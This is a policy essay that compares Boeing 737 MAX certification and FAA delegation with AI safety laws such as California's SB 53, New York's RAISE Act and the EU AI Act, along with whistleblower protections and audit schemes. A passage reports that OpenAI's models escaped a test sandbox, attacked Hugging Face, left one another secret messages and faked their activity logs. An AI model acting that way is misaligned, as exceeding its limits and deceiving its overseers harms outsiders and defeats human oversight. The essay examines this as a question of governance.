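When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It can't fine anyone or write rules, and courts can't use its conclusions in lawsuits over damages. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) on Flight 514 gave the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause, but the board also faulted the FAA for not clearing up confusing terminology the agency had known about for years.

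### When Boeing's employees act for the FAA

Designing an aircraft safely is a different problem, and American regulators have long relied on manufacturers to help with it. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every design, and the people who know a new system best usually work for the company that built it. So the FAA authorises some companies to do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives check whether parts of the company's aircraft meet the FAA's rules. They are supposed to represent the FAA in this work, but Boeing pays them.

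Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, while seeking approval for the 737 MAX. Of those who replied, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to Congress, and it appears in the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote that report without Republican support, and its language is often harsh, but it draws on Boeing's emails and test records.

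Boeing built the MAX, an update of a 1960s design, to compete with a more efficient new Airbus. Its engines were larger and in a different position, which could push the nose up too far in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when it wasn't too high.

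Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on that contract alone.

### Ten seconds in a simulator

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of failure within four seconds.

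The difference mattered because engineers limit how often a failure may occur according to its severity. A catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A major failure, which makes a flight harder but leaves the crew in control, may occur up to about once in 100,000 hours. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would react in time.

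Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours. MCAS could rely on that one sensor and just meet the standard for a major failure. But if one crew in a hundred reacted too slowly, the fault would cause a crash once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. If MCAS needed two independent sensors to agree, both would have to fail in the same hour for it to act on a wrong reading, and that would happen only about once in 10 billion hours.

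One slow response in a simulator can't show how often crews would be too slow, but it was a good reason to test more pilots, especially since a test pilot would presumably do better than most. Boeing instead kept its assumption, though it noted the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee that when he approved a redesign of MCAS in 2016, he didn't know about the result, or that the system used a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

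### What the FAA didn't hear

At least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it hadn't been required to share the documents that recorded the result. The committee agreed that the rules didn't require this, which is a serious flaw in them.

In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of a meeting, calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan. This was the wrong answer for the FAA, because its representative should have wanted a new function to get extra scrutiny.

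In March 2016, after test flights showed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing redesigned MCAS to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the change, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. After the redesign, Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed.

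After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer who was an authorised representative raised the right concern by asking colleagues how faulty sensor readings would affect MCAS. Boeing's test pilots and others dismissed it, and it never reached the FAA. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot fighting the system could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

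Boeing also kept quiet about a simpler fault. In August 2017 it found that a warning meant to alert pilots when the two sensors gave different readings didn't work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. An authorised representative accepted a plan to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and kept delivering aircraft with the fault.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention that the crew had cut power to the stabiliser.

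The next morning, the same aircraft took off with another crew as Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. As with Flight 514, an earlier crew had survived the same danger, but the most important information hadn't reached the next crew.

In Boeing's defence, pilots already knew a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and the crew on the earlier flight had shown that it worked. Boeing officials told American Airlines' pilots' union in November that the software and a trained pilot were meant to work as one system. But the earlier crew had needed a third pilot's help. Mica Endsley, an expert on human error and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that an MCAS failure gave pilots significantly different cues from an ordinary runaway stabiliser. Until that November, most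 MAX pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.

On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total death toll to 346.

### The FAA's own estimate

The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. On 3 December 2018, its staff estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet they expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

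The FAA's own figures make its decision not to ground the MAX look less reckless. Only about 350 MAXs were in service. If each aircraft flies for 25 to 30 years, 15 crashes over the life of the whole fleet would imply about a 1% chance that one of those 350 would crash before 10 March. The FAA had also told pilots how to respond, and Boeing expected to finish the repair within weeks. No other country's regulator grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash either.

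But the estimate was probably far too low. It assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, and the FAA had little reason to believe this after a crash in which the crew had not done so. The FAA's administrator didn't answer directly when the committee later asked whether the agency had known about Boeing's ten-second result. The agency had also removed the only mention of MCAS from a draft of its emergency instructions to pilots, because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse them.

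Money explains the FAA's failure less easily than Boeing's. The FAA would have lost no sales by grounding the MAX, but it would have had to cast doubt on a design it had approved 20 months earlier. The FDA's drug reviewers were in a similar position with Vioxx. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee that what the agency learned after the first crash, including the reliance on a single sensor, hadn't raised serious red flags for him. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, later than China, the European Union and Canada.

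### Why NASA's system couldn't do the same job

NASA's reporting system works because pilots can admit mistakes with few personal consequences. The lessons are often easy to apply, since an airport can move a sign without deciding whether the pilot was to blame. Pilots also have a stake in safety because they are on board the aircraft they report on.

Reporting that MCAS was unsafe would have been much riskier for a Boeing engineer, because it meant challenging the employer's product and perhaps a $400 million saving. A promise to waive an FAA penalty would not have protected the engineer from an angry manager. Someone also had to judge whether the concern was right, which NASA doesn't do. Pilots couldn't report problems with MCAS instead, because they had never heard of it. In November 2018 one American captain used NASA's system to complain bitterly about the MAX's manual, but NASA can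 only pass such warnings on.

Staff at AI developers could use a system like NASA's to share near misses with rival companies, separately from any legal duty to report incidents. For example, an engineer could report having accidentally given a model internet access during a test. The system would be much less useful for deciding whether the company should release that model.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to be careful. The MAX's 20-month grounding cost the company roughly $20 billion, about fifty times what it stood to lose on the Southwest contract. But its employees, like JPMorgan's traders, were responding to more immediate pressures, such as a deadline and a training target, and few of them would have seen the whole risk.

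### The reforms and the court case

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. These changes would have made it much harder to keep MCAS from the FAA's experts. The basic conflict remains, because the manufacturer still pays these employees. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the act found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them, but that managers could still affect their pay.

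The act also added requirements for safety assessments and studies of how pilots react. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10, which the FAA certified on 20 October 2026, was the first airliner to meet all of these requirements. Airlines have until October 2029 to fit existing MAX aircraft with better protection against false sensor readings.

The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), Boeing admitted responsibility in exchange for a deferred prosecution. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme, but a year later it agreed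 to drop the case on terms worth $1.1 billion.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the trial judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse, though he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". Victims' families appealed and lost in March 2026, and the appeals court declined to rehear the case in May. In 2022, a jury had acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, the only individual prosecutors charged.

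### Delegation in 2026

The FAA never ended delegation at Boeing, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. But it did take back the task of issuing the certificate each new aircraft needs before delivery, for the MAX in 2019 and, after finding production problems, for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight, which raised fresh doubts about how Boeing built its aircraft. The FAA capped production at 38 MAXs a month, and the limit had risen to 47 by summer 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

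From September 2025 the FAA tested whether it could trust Boeing with the certificates again. Its inspectors issued them one week and Boeing's employees the next, so the agency could compare what each side found. After eight months of similar results, the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all of them from 20 July. Boeing knew about the comparison, so its employees may have been more careful than usual. The results also concern assembly, which inspectors can check one aircraft at a time, so they are little evidence of how Boeing would handle another worrying simulator result while designing a new aircraft.

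## What must developers report by law, and who protects staff who speak up?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules, follow them and tell the state about certain incidents. New York will require much the same from January 2027. Officials in both states must review alarming reports but don't have to decide on a response, and neither law lets them stop a release or a training run because a model looks dangerous. The European Union can order a model off its market, but it doesn't approve models before release.

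### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets that state's rules. New York's are in the RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets broad duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

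| | California, SB 53 (as enacted) | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Developer must publish and follow it | Same | Code signatories send it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where needed |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay". The Code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
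| Internal deployment | Summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | No regular report on internal use alone |
| Outside review | Not required, but the developer must describe how it uses outsiders | Same | The Code expects independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
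| Must officials decide anything? | They must review incident reports | Same | No fixed duty to decide |
| Can they stop a release or training run? | No | Not on safety grounds | They can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market, but have no express power to halt training |

The two states' main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25.

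The penalties differ even more than the table suggests. If Anthropic kept earning at its third-quarter rate, 3% of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion, as much as the launch in the earlier release example was worth. That is about 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 while complaining that it wasn't specific enough, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a similar law that has some additional requirements.

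The federal government wants to override these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. That month California's attorney general and 23 others opposed a separate attempt through the Federal Communications Commission, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws without proposing federal safety frameworks or independent verification to replace them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and in November Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53.

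### What happens to an alarming result

Suppose the invented company with forty volunteers is large enough for SB 53 to apply. Its result of nine workable plans against four isn't an incident under the law, because nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived its developer. When the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It can do this in the system card, where it reports no statistically significant effect. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The company would argue that its statement qualifies because it is true that the effect wasn't statistically significant.

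If the company keeps the model for its own engineers instead, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. The law requires the office to protect these summaries from unauthorised access, but doesn't require anyone there to review them. Officials may pass incident reports and staff complaints to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law doesn't mention the summaries among the documents they may share. New York's law explicitly allows its officials to share such summaries.

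California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the company can change the framework first. It then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which could be enough time to release a model under looser rules before outsiders learn of the change. The law also doesn't set a minimum standard for tests, so it does little about a company that fails to look for dangers in its models.

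One section of New York's law resembles a licensing requirement, because no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not whether its models are safe. A company that never files one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the costs of a new office in the state department that regulates banks and insurers. That office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, without waiting for legislators, which may be more useful than the disclosure statement.

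The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act for these models, has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, with fines for refusing. But a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval unless the Commission intervenes, whereas a new drug needs FDA approval before it can be sold in the United States. Code signatories normally send their safety report on a model by the time they release it, so officials may have no time to study an alarming result before the release. Withdrawing a model in Europe also wouldn't stop the developer from using it in California.

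### The attack that California didn't have to hear about

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

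*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how this could be so. California, New York and Illinois all list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't physically hurt anyone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

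The attack arguably met the condition about tests. The law's text excludes only tests designed to see whether models would deceive their developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Arnold and Llerena were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on the attack. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the case for deception much stronger than when the state official testified. The remaining question is whether the attack showed a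 materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a developer could dispute that indefinitely.

The developer is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported. OpenAI's compliance framework describes how the company investigates an incident and analyses whether the law requires a report. If it decides that no report is required, the state may never learn of the incident. California's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done to Hugging Face days later, when Hugging Face told it. New York's deadline runs from the point when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. This makes it harder to gain time by putting off a formal decision, but it doesn't help if nobody is looking for incidents.

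Even a mandatory report can be very short. California and New York require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials would still need to know how hard the test environment was to escape, when the company noticed, and whether there had been earlier warnings. They would require reports of serious losses of control even when no one is harmed, and give officials power to investigate.

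One argument for a narrow definition is that a developer may run thousands of tests in which a model does something odd, and a small state office could easily miss an important report among trivial ones. But the law could separate the two without waiting for deaths, for instance by covering any attack on an outsider's computers. The EU's Code comes closer to this, with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI might have disputed whether the Code covered the attack, since one of the models was unreleased and the Act mainly concerns models on the European market. The Commission also couldn't yet impose fines in July.

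Because OpenAI had no legal duty to report, the public depended on what the company chose to let outside investigators examine. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

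### Enforcement so far

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors normally answer this way, but the disputed wording remained unresolved while OpenAI continued to sell the model.

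A similar complaint might be harder to bring now. The earlier one relied on the Preparedness Framework, but since May OpenAI has named its separate Frontier Governance Framework as the one that counts under SB 53. In that document, OpenAI describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as "exploratory". The Midas Project made another complaint in September, this time that OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its Astra models as promised, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

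Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily check, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first annual summary of the reports, with names removed, is due from January 2027.

California sued OpenAI in November under laws older than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered others by testing models in a flawed environment when it knew the models were dangerous. Because these laws are broad, a judge who agreed could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which no official can do under SB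 53. But courts act after the event and may take years to do so.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, even a prosecutor with subpoenas can struggle to get details that a short incident report leaves out.

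Other officials and groups have used general laws. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. In November, a few days before California filed its suit, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same unfair competition law.

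All this could discourage developers from disclosing incidents. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack when it arguably had no duty to report it, and subpoenas and lawsuits followed, which many people would say it deserved. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Pilots who report a mistake to NASA can escape a penalty, but SB 53 offers developers no similar protection.

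### A danger that breaks no law

Employees can tell the authorities what a company leaves out. Suppose a scientist at the invented company thinks nine against four is alarming and forty volunteers were too few, but her managers disagree and release the model. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation. But no law forbids the company to sell the model, so if it has followed its framework and published nothing false, she may have no violation to report. If her employer fired her for telling an official, that law might not protect her.

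Federal securities law has the same gap. Since Anthropic listed on the stock market, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected its employees if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. That could help someone who believes the company has hidden a danger from investors, but not if Anthropic described the danger accurately and went ahead anyway.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff criticise them over risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most contested request was that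 companies not retaliate against staff who made confidential information public after other channels had failed. A company could reasonably object that a worried employee might publish trade secrets, or details that would help someone build a weapon, and turn out to be wrong about the danger.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The letter followed a scandal over what OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that its exit agreements banned former employees from ever criticising the company or revealing that the ban existed. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused. He believed he was giving up shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

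Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to take back people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may not have read them closely, but the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Within days, the company told former employees that it wouldn't enforce the bans on criticising it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other, and that it would remove the bans from its exit papers.

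In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from talking to regulators, partly by making them give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was still the only one of the seven developers it assessed that had published its policy in full. Such policies can help staff who trust the company to apply them, but the company can change them.

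### Who SB 53 protects

SB 53 partly closes the gap by protecting certain employees who speak up when they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

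The scientist is probably covered, because SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw her results probably isn't, and neither is a contractor. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still use general whistleblower law to report that a company has violated SB 53, but not to report a danger that involves no violation.

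The law also protects her only if she reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague who is also covered and has the power to deal with the problem. It doesn't protect her if she tells journalists, the company's external evaluator or the people at risk. This limit protects trade secrets, but the attorney general can't stop a release under SB 53, so the model could still go on sale even if she follows every rule.

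SB 53's internal channel may be more useful before a release. Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously, give them monthly updates, and share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. OpenAI's old board learned about the early test of GPT-4 in India from an employee. Under SB 53, directors no longer depend on an employee happening to tell them directly, but a quarterly report could still reach them too late if a launch is three weeks away.

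New York's act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a channel for anonymous tips. Protection still depends largely on reporting a breach of the law, but the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, which gives staff more breaches to report than American law does.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the United States. It would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, so it would also protect the scientist's engineer colleague. Companies could not use employment contracts to make staff give up these rights.

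### What speaking up costs

Insiders have often exposed wrongdoing in other industries. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. These figures cover only frauds that came to light, so they can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

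In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their job significantly changed. Some might have lost their jobs anyway, and people who suffered are more likely to tell their stories, but the figure would still discourage a cautious employee.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. In health care, where whistleblowers who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, though. For instance, more staff may see the bills. Such rewards are also hard to offer for reporting a danger that breaks no law, because there is no fine to share. SB 53 doesn't offer a reward. If it did, even 30% of its maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, less than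 a fifth of what Kokotajlo thought he was giving up.

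## Who else could judge, and would it work better?

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson gave the company credit but worried about the competitors behind it. Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have strong reasons to release quickly to catch up, and OpenAI's decision doesn't bind them. A single outside judge could hold every developer to the same standard, which would also weaken the excuse that a rival would release anyway. In the earlier example, the firm accepts a 10% risk of disaster when it expects its rival to release a similar model, but only 1% when the rival's model stays off the market.

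Private auditors, licensed verifiers or government officials could judge whether models are dangerous, or developers could agree to pause together. The table compares these arrangements and includes a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and a California law, SB 813, signed in September 2026.

| Arrangement | Who finds the danger | Who judges it | Who pays | Who can say stop |
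| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private audit | The developer, and auditors who check its evidence | The auditor | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Licensed verifiers, FRONTIER Act | The developer and the verifier | The verifier, against a standard set by law | The developer, which hires the verifier | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Licensed verifiers, SB 813 | The developer and any verifier it chooses to hire | The verifier | The developer | The developer |
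| Approval before release | The developer and government testers | Officials | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Officials |
| Joint pause | The developers | The developers, under a shared rule | The developers | The developers together |

### Private audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that private firms and nonprofits check developers' safety claims much as accountants check company accounts. Auditors would see confidential material, interview staff and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it is never sold. Each finding would lapse when the facts behind it changed.

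The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the proposal's near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more and assess risks across the company. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception that mattered. Neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

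So for now, even a good audit would have to assume that the company was basically honest. Such an audit would still catch the invented company with forty volunteers, which never lied, because an auditor who saw its test plan and raw results would notice that the trial was too small to be reassuring. But the auditor might miss a company that changed its data before handing them over, as the maker of Tavneos did.

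An auditor can't stop a release either. Brundage and colleagues hope that customers, insurers and governments will insist on audits before they buy or insure AI systems. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American companies' financial auditors.

### Licensed verifiers

Dean Ball objects to regulation because AI changes too quickly for officials to define the best standards. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed instead that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

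SB 813 began as a similar scheme. In an early version summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Legislators later removed the presumption. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A completed audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

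In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the August amendments that made the law clearly voluntary, but still thought a state framework was premature. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that California also enacted AB 1405, which requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029.

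OpenAI endorsed both bills on 9 September, the day the governor signed SB 813. By then its support could hardly affect the outcome, and SB 813 no longer required anything of it. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, goes further on federal law in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), asking Congress for mandatory safety rules and independent assessments for the few companies at the frontier. He acknowledges that OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed some of the bills it now supports, and attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities. Such rules would burden OpenAI, but they would also bind its main rivals.

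The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal proposal. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in committee in early September. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. They would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate. These developers and somewhat smaller ones would also need a separate annual audit to check whether they had followed their own frameworks.

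FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, expects competing verifiers to keep improving their methods while fixed rules go out of date.

The bill's standard for safeguards requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to the release calculation for everyone affected. After one alarm, the model in that example has a 0.8% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of about $8 billion. The verifier should fail the model if the only benefit is the firm's $2 billion, but pass it if users also gain $8 billion. The verifier would therefore need an estimate of users' gains, which the developer would be eager to provide.

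The invented company would find it much harder to hide its forty volunteers from such a verifier, which could demand unredacted records. The verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. But the company would then have 14 days to say what it planned to fix, and the verifier would have another seven to judge the plan. Those three weeks are exactly the time left before the launch, and the bill doesn't require the company to delay the launch until the process is finished.

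If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the secretary could suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. A small chance that someone would use the model to build a weapon next year could easily not count as imminent.

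The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. A coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposes that kind of trade. In a September letter to Senate leaders, it asked for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026).

### Approval before release

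Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could go on sale unless an official found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An approval law would keep it off the market until the developer had shown it was safe enough, as drug companies must for new drugs. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. In October, METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low but found the company's report far from adequate to rule out misalignment. An official who required proof of safety would have had to refuse models that METR considered unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

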